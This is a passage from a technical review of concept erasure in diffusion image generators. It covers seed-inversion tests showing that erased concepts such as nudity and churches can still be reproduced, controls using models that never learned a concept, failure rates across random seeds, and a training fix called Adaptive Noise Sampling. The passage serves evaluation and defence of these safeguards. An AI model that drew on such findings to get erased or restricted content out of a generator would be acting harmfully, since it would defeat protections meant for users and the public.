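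Rusanovsky and colleagues repeated the nudity test on four erased models with null-text inversion, which finds a seed and also adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt, but the results were inconclusive. The unaltered model reached a PSNR of 30.08 dB, and three of the four erased models came within 1.2 dB of it. SalUn's PSNR fell to 26.98 dB, and its detection rate fell from 99% to 86%. This was the study's largest loss of PSNR after erasure, and it occurred with the inversion method they consider weaker. They also tested a version of UCE on Flux, a generator with a different architecture, where the PSNR for nudity was 35.77 dB before erasure and 35.76 dB after. Other researchers had already found this version of UCE ineffective, so the match fits either explanation.

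A control model that never learned the concept could distinguish between the explanations, because it would have no memory of it to recover. The study doesn't include one, and its unaltered model can't serve as the control because it has learned all six concepts.

### Many seeds for one picture

A second set of experiments starts from a single picture and searches for several seeds that reproduce it. The seeds must be far apart, because slight variations on one seed would prove little.

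Rusanovsky and colleagues search for seeds that reproduce a chosen picture, the query. They start each search from an unrelated COCO photograph, the support image. First they adjust a latent until it decodes to the support image, then they adjust it further until it decodes to something close to the query. They allow 3,000 adjustment steps for the decoder. Finally, they run the diffusion model backwards from the adjusted latent to a seed. A different support image gives a different seed. They do this for five queries per concept, with at least ten support images per query.

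Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how far apart the seeds are. It is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. The average distance for each concept ranged from 0.61 for Van Gogh to 0.80 for parachutes, and the unaltered model's averages covered the same range. For the garbage truck with 1,000 seeds, the mean distance was 0.71, the standard deviation was 0.02 and the smallest distance was 0.56.

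The copies are worse than in the single-seed test. PSNR for churches fell to between 22.92 and 23.51 dB in the erased models, below the study's threshold for high quality. The unaltered model scored 22.96 dB, within the same range. Rusanovsky and colleagues suspect that searching for many seeds is less efficient than an unconstrained search for one.

They also report that the relative distance is lower in these experiments. Their tables support this for parachutes, garbage trucks and most of the nudity models, but the distance is higher for Van Gogh and tench in every model, and for churches in most of them. The ESD model that erased Van Gogh reaches 6.57, far above anything in the single-seed test, but this is weak evidence of successful erasure because the unaltered model already scores 4.89.

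All these seeds are compatible with a one-to-one diffusion map, because the experiment accepts near-copies and many latents can decode to those. At the 23 dB tolerance, a typical pixel may be off by 18 brightness levels. The search probably leaves traces of the support image in the directions of latent space that affect the decoder's output least, and inversion then carries these traces back to the seed.

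In their supplement, Rusanovsky and colleagues describe other ways of starting the search. The encoder returns a narrow distribution of latents for each picture, and ten samples from it gave good copies but practically identical seeds. With much more noise added to the samples, the seeds were 0.80 apart, but the copies fell to 13.1 dB and barely resembled the picture. Starting the decoder search from random latents gave copies at 31.9 dB and seeds 0.54 apart. The number of well-separated seeds for a picture therefore depends on how good the copies have to be and how far apart the seeds have to lie.

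### Is there a sphere of memories?

For one query, Rusanovsky and colleagues measured the distance from each of these seeds to the seed that ordinary inversion had found for the same picture. The mean distance was 152.14, with a standard deviation of 2.72, or 2% of the mean. The spread was similarly narrow for other queries. They concluded that the seeds lie, with high probability, on a sphere centred on the ordinary seed. This finding prompted their two questions about remapping, because adding support images would apparently yield any number of seeds on the sphere.

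Most of this follows from the geometry of high dimensions. Two vectors of length $r$ at cosine distance $d$ are $r\sqrt{2d}$ apart. For seeds of length 128 at cosine distance 0.70, that gives

$$128 \times \sqrt{1.4} \approx 151.5$$

which is the radius of the sphere, near enough. The seeds have roughly normal length and form roughly the same angle with the ordinary seed, so they can't help being at roughly the same distance from it.

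Seeds unrelated to the picture also form such a sphere. Random seeds lie about 181 from any fixed seed of normal length, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, or 0.5% of the mean. These distances vary less than those of the recovered seeds, so a narrow spread isn't evidence of memory.

The 1,000 garbage-truck seeds are about as far from each other as recovered seeds are from the ordinary seed, so the ordinary seed is also not a centre in any special sense. Their average cosine distance is 0.71, which puts them about 152 apart if their lengths are normal. Points scattered at random over a sphere of radius 152 around the ordinary seed would be about 215 apart in this many dimensions.

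Both facts fit a simpler description, in which all seeds for a picture, including the ordinary one, share a component of length 70, and the rest of each seed, of length 107, points in its own direction. Any two seeds are then about 152 apart. If there is a sphere, its centre is the shared component, and the ordinary seed lies on its surface with the others.

The garbage-truck seeds have an average cosine similarity of 0.29, whereas independent random seeds have a similarity of 0, give or take 0.008. Something about the picture or the search method pulls the garbage-truck seeds in a common direction. The cause could be the picture's rough layout, but the study doesn't test this.

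The region also has extremely low probability. A ball of radius 160 around the ordinary seed would contain nearly all the seeds recovered for that query, but a random draw lands in such a ball with probability below $10^{-130}$. Redirecting every seed in the ball, rather than just a list of seeds, would still make no difference users could notice unless the change spread further.

### The scrambled church

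Rusanovsky and colleagues knew that inversion might be too powerful for their purpose, so they tested it on a picture that no model should have learned. They cut a photograph of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the shuffled image using a model that had erased churches. They then moved the patches of the reconstruction back to their original places.

The restored picture still bore some relation to a church. Its similarity to the word "church", as measured by the image-and-text model CLIP, was only 10% lower than the original photograph's, but a church classifier's score fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. Rusanovsky and colleagues found it worrying that a model could generalise to such a strange picture, because this ability seems to work against erasure.

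They also argued that the test gave sensible results, because the scrambled picture did worse on both measures. Its PSNR was only 15 dB, a typical error of 45 brightness levels, and its seed had an NLL of 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church.

The difference in NLL is about nine standard deviations of random draws. The intact church's seed is 2.2 standard deviations below the average for such draws, and the scrambled church's is 7.1 above. But 7.1 standard deviations is also the root-mean-square gap for the ordinary church photographs that the unaltered model inverted. Likelihood would therefore not have singled out the scrambled picture's seed, which is about as untypical as the seeds of real churches in the unaltered model.

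PSNR does separate the two. Rusanovsky and colleagues rely on it because, when a reconstruction misses its target, the seed's likelihood reflects the reconstruction and is little guide to the target. That reasoning seems right, but a shuffled mosaic is hard to reproduce for reasons unrelated to whether a model can generate churches, such as the sharp edges between patches. This test also uses only one picture. A smooth, natural photograph of something unfamiliar would be a better check.

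The other limitation they discuss is that their analysis needs the model's weights, so it reveals little about a generator that people can use only through a website.

### Do the old seeds still work?

Each of these experiments searched for seeds in the erased model itself. High PSNR therefore doesn't show that a church's *original* seeds survived, because inversion may have found new ones. Testing survival requires finding a seed in the model before erasure and using it in the model afterwards.

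No published replication or direct criticism of the study seems to exist yet, although later evaluations such as *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) cite it. However, *M-ErasureBench*, a benchmark by Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), includes the missing comparison. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplane, cat and truck, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that trains against hostile prompts. They generated their test pictures with the unaltered model, using 150 prompts per category.

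The researchers inverted each picture with plain DDIM inversion, using the erased model in some runs and the unaltered one in others. In both cases, the erased model then generated a new picture from the recovered seed, and an object detector checked it for the erased category. They repeated the test with four prompts: the category's name, the word "object", the word "image", and an empty prompt. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that contained the erased category.

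| Method | Name, random seed | Name, seed from erased model | Name, seed from unaltered model | No prompt, seed from erased model | No prompt, seed from unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5 | 57.5 | 39.5 | 92.9 | 57.3 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 91.2 | 34.7 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 59.7 | 28.0 | 94.4 | 79.0 |

With random seeds and prompts naming the category, the unaltered model drew it 96.1% of the time.

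When seeds found in the unaltered model are reused after erasure, 60% to 72% of the pictures no longer contain the category. A new search in the erased model finds seeds that work considerably more often. This is what one would expect if erasure redirects many old seeds and the pictures acquire new ones. It counts against the idea that these methods leave a concept's seeds untouched, because untouched seeds should still produce an airplane when the prompt asks for one. Old and new seeds do equally well only for UCE with no prompt. UCE changes the effect of particular words, so it should change little when the prompt is empty.

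Weng and colleagues report no inversion results on this benchmark for the unaltered model, so their results don't show how many seeds would have failed even without erasure.

This matters because DDIM inversion is approximate, and its accuracy depends on the prompt. The experiments generated pictures with guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the difference between the network's noise estimates with and without the prompt, here by a factor of 7.5. Earlier work cited by Garibi and colleagues found that guidance magnifies inversion errors. With an empty prompt there is no difference to exaggerate, so the picture should be reproduced more accurately. The very high rates in the empty-prompt column may partly reflect this accurate copying.

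The same mechanism might explain UCE's surprising 91.2% when the prompt names the category, though the benchmark doesn't check this. If UCE has made the name nearly equivalent to an empty prompt, guidance has little to amplify, and inversion works nearly as well as with no prompt. More thorough erasure of the word would then produce a higher score on a test meant to detect failed erasure.

Seeds from a different model can also produce the erased concept. With seeds from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and no prompt, the rates were 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. For ESD and Receler, these seeds worked better than those from version 1.4, the model that had undergone erasure. Weng and colleagues suggest that such seeds fall outside the region where erasure training suppressed the concept, although for UCE the version 1.4 seeds worked better.

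Much like Rusanovsky and colleagues, they interpret their results as showing that current methods disrupt the alignment between text and pictures without fully erasing the concept. They also tried a countermeasure that leaves the weights unchanged. Partway through generation, it locates the part of the picture that corresponds to the concept and replaces it with fresh noise. With seeds recovered from the erased model and no prompt, the rate fell from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to about 54% for UCE. The countermeasure diverted many of these seeds to other pictures, but they had searched for the seeds without it, and a new search with it running might find others.

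## Seeds for images a model never learned

*Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) comes close to supplying the missing control, a model that never learned the concept, though its purpose was different. The researchers wanted to produce kinds of images missing from a model's training data, such as pictures of galaxies, without changing the model's weights.

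### Churches from a model of dogs

Zhu and colleagues' main example is a diffusion model trained only on photographs of dogs' faces. It takes no prompt. It also has no autoencoder, so its seed has one number for every colour value in a 256 × 256 picture, or 196,608 in all. They took pictures from several categories that were not in the training data, used DDIM inversion to find a seed for each picture, and ran the model forwards from those seeds.

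| Pictures | Reconstruction error | Angle between two seeds | Distance between two seeds | Distance from centre of dog seeds | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 | 89.7° | 607.4 | – | – |
| Human faces | 0.073 | 89.7° | 611.4 | 33.3 | 97% |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 | 89.8° | 611.2 | 26.0 | 99% |
| Churches | 0.074 | 89.7° | 609.9 | 33.2 | 99% |
| Galaxies | 0.067 | 89.1° | 612.4 | 54.7 | 100% |
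| Simulated dust clouds | 0.077 | 87.6° | 609.1 | 60.8 | 100% |

The reconstruction error is the mean absolute difference between the original and the copy. The model reconstructed churches about as accurately as dogs. It reconstructed galaxies more accurately, perhaps because much of each picture is black. Zhu and colleagues list errors between 0.062 and 0.092 for four methods of inverting another type of generator, using human faces and models that had learned human faces. The dog model therefore copies faces about as well as those methods do.

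Rusanovsky and colleagues considered whether inversion might be too powerful for their purpose, and were partly reassured when it reconstructed a scrambled image of a church poorly. But with the dog model, inversion reconstructed intact photographs of churches well. So in practice as well as in theory, a seed that produces a church doesn't show that a model retains the concept of a church, and the nearly identical PSNR before and after erasure may not show it either.

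The dog model can also produce churches that aren't copies. Zhu and colleagues inverted 1,000 pictures from an unfamiliar category to recover their seeds. They fitted a normal distribution to those seeds, drew random samples from it, and looked for new seeds on curved paths between the samples and the recovered seeds. They rejected about 84% of the candidates because their angles or distances didn't match those of the recovered seeds.

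They scored the results by FID, a standard measure of the distance between a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones, where lower is better. Averaged over four base models that had learned different categories, the churches scored 64.8. Half an hour of ordinary fine-tuning on church pictures gave 192.5. So if the search for a seed started from pictures of churches, even a new church from an erased model wouldn't prove that the model still remembered churches.

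### Whether the seeds look foreign

Zhu and colleagues assume that a randomly drawn seed produces a dog. They don't report how many do, but the assumption is hard to doubt. So a model that has learned only dogs can have a seed for every church photograph in the test and still have a negligible chance of producing a church in ordinary use.

They also trained a linear classifier for each unfamiliar category to separate its seeds from dog seeds, using 70% of the seeds for training and the remaining 30% for testing. The classifier was right 97% of the time for human faces and at least 99% of the time for every other category. They attributed the lower accuracy on faces to the resemblance between people's faces and dogs' faces.

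The distances between centres support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In $d$ dimensions, two round normal clouds can be separated once their centres are more than roughly $d^{1/4}$ apart, which is about 21 here, and all five categories exceed that. But the rule describes how the required distance grows with dimension, so 21 isn't an exact cut-off. Chance also adds to the distances. If each centre is the average of 1,000 seeds, two batches from the same cloud would have centres about 19 apart, not far below the 26 for bedrooms. The classifier is better evidence because Zhu and colleagues tested it on seeds it hadn't been trained on.

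Examining what an erased model's church seeds look like would therefore be a better test than checking whether they exist. They might resemble the seeds for things the model still draws, such as barns and houses, or the seeds for things it never learned.

Seed likelihood is a poor test of whether a model has learned a concept. Two dog seeds of equal length that are 89.7° and 607.4 apart must each be about 430.6 long. The same calculation gives 432.4 for churches, 436.5 for galaxies and 440.0 for dust clouds, while random seeds are about 443.4 long. The dog seeds are therefore the least typical, even though dogs are the only category the model learned. With dogs as the reference set, the relative distance would be about 0.7 for churches and 0.3 for galaxies, although Rusanovsky and colleagues expect a high value for an absent concept. This calculation assumes that seeds within a category have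 similar lengths, and that the angles and distances, like the classifier results, come from the fully noised end of the process.

Church seeds may differ from dog seeds only because churches look different from dogs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that recovered seeds keep faint visual features of their pictures, which the classifier could use. Testing the classifier on seeds from a model trained on both churches and dogs would help check this. If it still separated the two sets, it would be detecting the subject of the picture, not whether the model had learned it. The study doesn't report such a test.

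Adding fresh noise during generation reveals another difference. Zhu and colleagues show a human face that the dog model reproduces faithfully under deterministic sampling. As they increase the fresh noise added at each step, the face gradually turns into something like a dog. Presumably the noise overwrites what came from the seed, and the network replaces it with what it has learned. A model that had learned faces should instead produce another face.

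This might help with erased models too, but the amount of noise a picture withstands isn't a simple measure of how foreign it is to the model. In the paper's examples, churches withstood more noise than cats did, even though cats are much more like the dogs the model had learned. The paper's explanation is that the seeds of similar categories lie closer together, so the model pulls a cat into its own category more easily than it does a church.

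### The picture inside the seed

The dog model reproduces every church with the same weights. Only the seed changes, so the details of each church must come from the seed. The seed can hold them because it has as many numbers as the picture, or as the latent in Stable Diffusion. A one-to-one map can rearrange all the information in a picture without losing any. On this view, inversion uses the network to encode the picture as something close to noise, and generation decodes it.

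Seeds also select among native images, since one seed gives a spaniel and another a poodle. But a random seed gives a dog without anyone searching for one, so whatever makes the picture a dog comes from the network. To get a church from this model, someone has to start with pictures of churches. With an erased model, the experimenter also starts with a picture of a church, so the inversion result alone can't show whether the church came from the network or the experimenter.

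Some of the encoding is easy to detect. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) generated pictures from known random seeds, inverted them with plain DDIM inversion, and compared the recovered seeds with the originals. Within small patches of each seed, they looked for positions whose values rose and fell together, and averaged the 20 strongest correlations. Pure noise scores about 0.04 because the measure includes only the strongest chance correlations.

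| Model | Random seeds | Recovered seeds | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.039 | 0.382 | 0.964 |
| ADM, 64 × 64 pixels | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.925 |
| ADM, 256 × 256 pixels | 0.039 | 0.161 | 0.960 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0.039 | 0.498 | 0.936 |
| Latent diffusion, faces | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.645 |
| DiT | 0.041 | 0.103 | 0.748 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.036 | 0.155 | 0.637 |

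In six of the seven models, recovered seeds are at least 2.5 times as correlated as random ones. The exception is the face model. Staniszewski and colleagues attribute this to its uniform training pictures, which show centred heads against mostly plain backgrounds.

The traces are strongest in smooth parts of the picture, such as a clear sky or a bare wall, where the numbers in the recovered seed vary too little. They come from the approximation that plain DDIM inversion makes at each step. In smooth areas, about 60% of the resulting error arises in the first tenth of the steps. Using more steps weakens the traces but doesn't remove them. With DeepFloyd IF, the correlation falls from 0.50 at 100 steps to 0.25 at 1,000, which is still about six times the level of random noise.

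ReNoise didn't remove the traces either. In a separate comparison on Stable Diffusion XL, random seeds scored 0.08, seeds from plain inversion 0.16, and seeds from three versions of ReNoise 0.13 or 0.14. Rusanovsky and colleagues used ReNoise to recover seeds from erased models, and those seeds probably carry similar traces, although the model and settings were different.

The traces also carry some of the old picture into new ones, even when the prompt changes. Staniszewski and colleagues generated pictures with new prompts, starting from either the original random seeds or the recovered ones. With DeepFloyd IF, pictures from the recovered seeds were more similar to the old pictures (0.42 on a measure of visual similarity, compared with 0.34 for the original seeds) and matched the new prompts less well.

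None of this necessarily affects a seed's likelihood, which depends only on the sum of its squared numbers. Sorting a random seed's numbers from smallest to largest produces a smooth ramp from dark to light. Random draws would practically never produce that pattern, but the sorted seed has the same sum of squares and therefore the same likelihood. Rearranging the numbers into a faint outline of a church wouldn't change the likelihood either.

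Traces don't show that a seed is foreign. The models in this study generated the pictures themselves from random seeds, so each picture already had a native seed, but plain inversion still left traces.

A clean seed also doesn't show that the network supplied the picture. When Staniszewski and colleagues replaced the first of 50 inversion steps with ordinary random noise, the correlation for DeepFloyd IF dropped from 0.64 to 0.06, close to the 0.05 of random seeds in that test, but the reconstruction error stayed at about 0.07. The visible outline is thus a by-product of an inaccurate step, and a picture can still return from a seed without it. A comparison between church seeds and barn seeds would be informative only if it used the same inversion method on equally smooth pictures.

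Staniszewski and colleagues also trained two small models from scratch and saved copies during training. They generated pictures with the finished models and inverted them with the earlier copies. The distance between recovered and original seeds hardly changed after an early stage of training, while the quality of generated pictures kept improving. At least by this measure, inversion depends little on how much a model learns after that stage.

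Researchers had met versions of this problem before diffusion models became popular. In *Image2StyleGAN* (2019), Abdal, Qin and Wonka found inputs that made a generator trained on human faces reproduce cats and cars. They had extra freedom because they set a separate input for each layer of the network, which ordinary generation doesn't do. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky showed in *Deep Image Prior* (2018) that an untrained network can be fitted to almost any single image, although the fitting changes the network's weights and not the seed. In *Invertible Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2020), Asim and colleagues repaired damaged images with invertible networks because these have no representation error, meaning that every image has an exact input, including images unlike the training data.

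### Controls closer to Stable Diffusion

The model of dogs' faces is small, has learned a single category and takes no prompt, so a defender of the seed tests could object that it is a poor stand-in for Stable Diffusion. But some of the differences between the two models weaken this objection. Stable Diffusion has learned about towers, arches, windows and stone from many other buildings, so it should reproduce an unfamiliar church more easily than the dog model does. Its decoder also learned from a broad collection of pictures, and the usual erasure methods don't alter it.

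Other differences between the models leave room for doubt. A seed in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a twelfth as many numbers as one in the model without prompts, so it has less room for fine detail, although the latent it must reproduce is equally small. Inversion with the prompt "church" may also behave differently in an erased model, and a model without prompts can't be used to test this. The results from dogs show that good reconstructions can occur without memory, but not how good they would be in a version of Stable Diffusion that had never learned from churches.

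An untrained network is a more extreme control. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that even a randomly initialised diffusion model can be made to reproduce a target picture. After tightening their test to exclude such cases, they still conclude that erased models retain visual knowledge.

A much closer control already exists for artistic style. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built Blank Canvas Diffusion to test whether a model needs to learn from paintings before it can pick up a painter's style from a few examples. The model follows the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and takes prompts, but they trained it on 9.1 million captioned photographs. They removed pictures whose captions mentioned art, then used an image-and-text model to remove others that looked like art.

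They inspected 10,000 of the remaining pictures by hand and found no paintings. About 70 contained other kinds of art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. By comparison, they estimate that about a third of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain art. They also trained a new autoencoder on the photographs and used a text encoder trained only on text, so that knowledge of paintings couldn't enter through either component.

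Blank Canvas Diffusion would therefore be a good model for testing what inversion finds for Van Gogh's paintings when a model has never learned them. Ren and colleagues did use inversion, but only to restyle pictures. They partly inverted each picture towards noise, then generated a new version from that point using a new prompt and an add-on trained on 9 to 50 paintings by the chosen artist. They don't report whether the model without the add-on can reproduce a painting from a recovered seed. I found no inversion test of a diffusion model retrained without a particular concept, though one may exist.

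The results of such a test would need careful interpretation, because Blank Canvas Diffusion differs from Stable Diffusion in more than its exposure to art. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned from about 600 million pictures, and it does better on everyday photographs, with an FID of 12.5 on COCO compared with 23.6 for Blank Canvas Diffusion. If Blank Canvas Diffusion copied Van Gogh's paintings badly, this might be because it copies everything less well, so its score on paintings would have to be compared with its score on photographs. Its training data also still contains roughly 65,000 pictures with some kind of art despite the filtering, if the hand-checked sample is representative.

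## Experiments that draw seeds at random

Most people who use a model with a concept erased type a prompt and get a random seed, rather than searching for one. To learn how often they would see the erased concept, an experimenter has to generate many images this way and count the ones that show it. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) did this for nudity, mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

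### One seed against twenty

The experiment used 200 prompts from the nudity section of Six-CD, a benchmark for concept removal. Each model generated one image per prompt with the benchmark's fixed seed, then 20 per prompt with random seeds, which gave 4,000 random-seed images per method. Open-NSFW2, a nudity classifier that was not used to train the models, scored every image, and a score above 0.5 counted as a failure.

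The test covered nine methods, including four not yet described in this report. MACE edits the attention weights and adds small trained adapters. ACE (a different method from AC) and EAP fine-tune the network. SAFREE adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation without changing the weights.

The last column of the table gives the re-emergence rate. To measure it, Komaei Koma and colleagues excluded every prompt that had failed with the fixed seed, ran the rest with 20 other seeds, and recorded the percentage of images that showed nudity.

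| Method | Failures with one seed (of 200) | Failures with 20 seeds (of 4,000) | Re-emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 169 (84.5%) | 3,408 (85.2%) | 70% |
| FMN | 152 (76.0%) | 3,245 (81.1%) | 55% |
| SAFREE | 82 (41.0%) | 1,436 (35.9%) | 31% |
| UCE | 71 (35.5%) | 1,339 (33.5%) | 25% |
| MACE | 61 (30.5%) | 1,235 (30.9%) | 22% |
| EAP | 65 (32.5%) | 1,142 (28.6%) | 25% |
| Receler | 39 (19.5%) | 693 (17.3%) | 12% |
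| ESD | 28 (14.0%) | 510 (12.75%) | 7% |
| ACE | 28 (14.0%) | 491 (12.3%) | 4% |
| SalUn | 4 (2.0%) | 88 (2.2%) | 1% |

SalUn had by far the fewest failures but damaged the model most. The model's FID on everyday photographs worsened from 17.83 to 22.97. SalUn also did less well at matching harmless prompts, such as "a person" in place of "a nude person", so some of its success may come from following prompts badly.

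Komaei Koma and colleagues call the pattern "probabilistic forgetting" and warn that testing with one fixed seed gives an illusion of safety. They are right about individual prompts. A prompt that looked safe under UCE produced nudity in a quarter of later attempts. But the overall rate hardly changed when they used 20 seeds instead of one, because a test of 200 prompts already averages over 200 outcomes. ESD's rate went from 14.0% to 12.75%, and across the nine methods the rate rose for three and fell for six, never by much more than five percentage points.

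Re-emergence also occurs without erasure. The unaltered model has the highest rate, 70%. Any generator that draws a concept only some of the time will, by chance, appear unable to draw it on some prompts.

Still, prompts that passed once were less likely to fail later. With ESD, 172 prompts passed, and 7% of their 3,440 later images failed, or about 240. If these images are among the same 4,000, the other 270 or so failures came from the 28 prompts that failed at the start, a failure rate of about 48%. So some prompts are much riskier than others, which affects how much we can conclude from the 4,000 images.

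### What counts as a failure

Five people also judged images from 100 of the prompts, again with 20 seeds each. They found nudity in 24.0% of ESD's images, nearly twice the classifier's 12.75%. NudeNet, another classifier, flagged only 5.3% of ESD's images in the 20-seed test. The estimated concept probability for ESD therefore varies more than fourfold depending on the judge, while using 20 seeds instead of one changed it by about a tenth. The people judged images from only half the prompts, which might explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

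The human and automatic results rank the methods in broadly the same order, but their rates often differ, although Komaei Koma and colleagues say the results match closely. For ACE, people counted 491 failures in 2,000 images, and the classifier counted 491 in 4,000. The identical totals may be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Training on the seeds that still work

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to how erasure methods choose seeds during training. Methods such as ESD and ACE draw them from the standard normal distribution, just as users do. Once most seeds have stopped producing nudity, most updates use images with no nudity to erase, and adding more updates risks damaging the model's other outputs.

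Their remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, keeps the erasure method's own loss and changes which seeds it learns from. Each update works like this:

1. Pick a prompt for the concept, draw 20 seeds at random, and let the current model generate a finished picture from each.
2. Score every picture between 0 and 1 for the presence of the concept, using a classifier that stays fixed. For nudity this is NudeNet, so that Open-NSFW2 can serve as an independent judge later.
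3. Divide each score by the average of all 20 scores plus a tiny constant. The result says how much the seed should count.
4. Keep the four seeds that count most.
5. Add noise to their pictures, compute the erasure loss on each, multiply it by the number from step 3, and adjust the network.

The next update starts with 20 new seeds and the newly adjusted network. Before the cut to four seeds, the objective is

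$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{c,t,z,\epsilon}\left[\frac{A_\theta(z,c)}{Z_\theta(c)+\gamma}\;\mathcal L(\theta;z_t,c,\epsilon)\right],\qquad Z_\theta(c)=\mathbb E_z\big[A_\theta(z,c)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a random seed, $A_\theta(z,c)$ is the classifier's score for the picture generated from that seed, and $\mathcal L$ is the erasure loss on a noisy version of that picture. The constant $\gamma$, set to 0.0001, stops the fraction from becoming 0/0 as the concept disappears. Training treats the fraction as a fixed number to avoid backpropagating through every generation step.

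If the classifier output only 0 or 1, $Z_\theta(c)$ would be the concept probability, and apart from $\gamma$ the objective would average the loss over exactly the seeds in $S_\theta(c)$, the set that produces the concept. For text-to-image diffusion models, this is the closest existing attempt to act on a concept's seeds. It can also redirect seeds that did not produce the concept in the original model. If an update makes a new seed produce nudity, that seed can be drawn in a later batch and get a high score.

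This is only partly remapping, because the erasure method's loss, rather than a person, determines what each seed produces in place of nudity.

| Base method | Failures before (of 4,000) | Failures after (of 4,000) | Re-emergence before | Re-emergence after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 | 201 | 7% | 2% | 18.49 | 18.32 |
| ACE | 491 | 60 | 4% | 0.5% | 18.45 | 18.97 |
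| EAP | 1,142 | 638 | 25% | 10% | 16.70 | 17.75 |
| Receler | 693 | 326 | 12% | 6% | 18.66 | 17.27 |

Human judges also saw improvements in all four models, but of different sizes. The failure rate they reported fell from 24.0% to 2.75% for ESD, a bigger drop than the classifier measured, and only from 33.0% to 21.8% for Receler.

The ACE run took 500 updates, so it scored 10,000 seeds and learned from 2,000 of them. The test used other random seeds, which almost certainly lay at a distance of about 181 from every training seed, yet failures still fell by 88%. The geometry of seed space didn't show how far a change would spread beyond the training seeds, but here it spread very widely, presumably because every seed passes through the same network with similar prompts.

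Picking the worst seeds from a large batch may not be the main reason for the gains. In one variant, Komaei Koma and colleagues drew only four seeds per update and kept all four. Failures still fell to 95 for ACE and 238 for ESD, roughly nine tenths of the improvement from the full method. The uneven weighting, or something else that differed between the runs, probably matters more. For example, standard ACE training takes 2,000 updates, not 500. The shorter training took 7 hours 20 minutes instead of 4 hours 40 minutes, because it included generating the candidate pictures.

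### Objects and newer generators

The results for everyday objects are mixed. Komaei Koma and colleagues erased ten categories one at a time, generated 500 pictures of each erased category with different random seeds, and used a separate classifier to identify the object in each picture.

| Base method | Erased category recognised, before | Erased category recognised, after | Other categories recognised, before | Other categories recognised, after |
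|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 1.2% | 1.0% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Receler | 0.1% | 0.7% | 72.5% | 79.9% |
| ACE | 1.0% | 1.3% | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| EAP | 0.0% | 1.1% | 75.6% | 76.8% |

Adaptive Noise Sampling preserved other objects better, but for three of the four methods the erased object appeared slightly more often. Much of the rise in two of them came from churches, whose rate went from 1.8% to 5.4% for ACE and from 0.4% to 4.4% for Receler. The researchers consider the trade-off worthwhile because the standard versions had erased too much.

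Few seeds still produced the concept, so random draws would also often miss it. If a concept appears in 1% of draws, a batch of 20 seeds contains no example 82% of the time. This explains why erasure did not improve, but not why it got worse. If the object runs also used fewer updates than usual, gentler training might explain both the better preservation and the weaker erasure.

The training classifier also affected the results. With EfficientNet, all four methods preserved other objects better, and erasure changed little. With MobileNetV2, the erased object returned more often under all four methods, and three of them preserved other objects slightly less well.

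Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested nudity on three newer generators. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Adaptive Noise Sampling cut failures in the 20-seed test from 673 to 250 for ESD and from 1,413 to 985 for EAP. They tried only one base method on each of the other two generators. Adding Adaptive Noise Sampling to the DUO method cut failures on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of the older network design, from 1,245 in 4,000 images to 938. Adding it to EraseAnything cut failures on FLUX.1 [dev] from 1,002 to 703, compared with 1,554 for the unaltered model. These reductions of 25% and 30% suggest that the idea transfers, though it works much less well than with ACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nudity still appeared in 23% of images from Stable Diffusion 3 and 18% from FLUX.

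### Which criterion these tests address

Counting failures among random seeds tests the output criterion, at least for the prompts used. Searching for seeds can give a very different result. An ESD model with churches erased produced a recognisable church for 2.6% of random seeds, compared with 73.8% for the unaltered model. Yet inversion found seeds from which an ESD model reproduced church photographs about as well as before erasure.

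Random draws can show that a model fails the seed criterion, but not that it meets it. Almost every random seed has typical likelihood, so one clear picture of the concept is enough to show that a likely seed survives. Even after Adaptive Noise Sampling, the ACE model in the main test failed 60 times, which is enough to show without inversion that it falls short of the criterion. Zero failures would not have shown that it met the criterion, because any surviving seeds might be too rare for 4,000 draws to hit. Komaei Koma and colleagues similarly concede that very rare seeds may have escaped their sampling and that they have reduced probabilistic forgetting, not certified removal.

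The "regions" they describe in noise space also call for some caution. They illustrate them with a two-dimensional map of 4,000 seeds, coloured by classifier score and smoothed between the points. A flat map can't preserve the distances between thousands of seeds that all lie about equally far apart, so much of the pattern of peaks and valleys may come from how the map was drawn, though the failure counts don't depend on it.

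### What zero failures would prove

Suppose a model had produced no failures in $n$ independent draws. If its true failure probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 4,000 draws this bound is 0.075%. A perfect score would be compatible with up to 750 failures in a million images, which could be a lot for a popular service. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would require about three million clean images. Komaei Koma and colleagues report that each of their candidate pictures took roughly 2.2 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, three million images would take 77 days, and confirming a rate of one in a trillion would take about 200,000 years.

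The bound also assumes that the classifier labels every image correctly. If it misses half of the failures, finding none in 4,000 images only limits the failure rate to about 0.15%, not 0.075%.

### Why 4,000 images are not 4,000 independent draws

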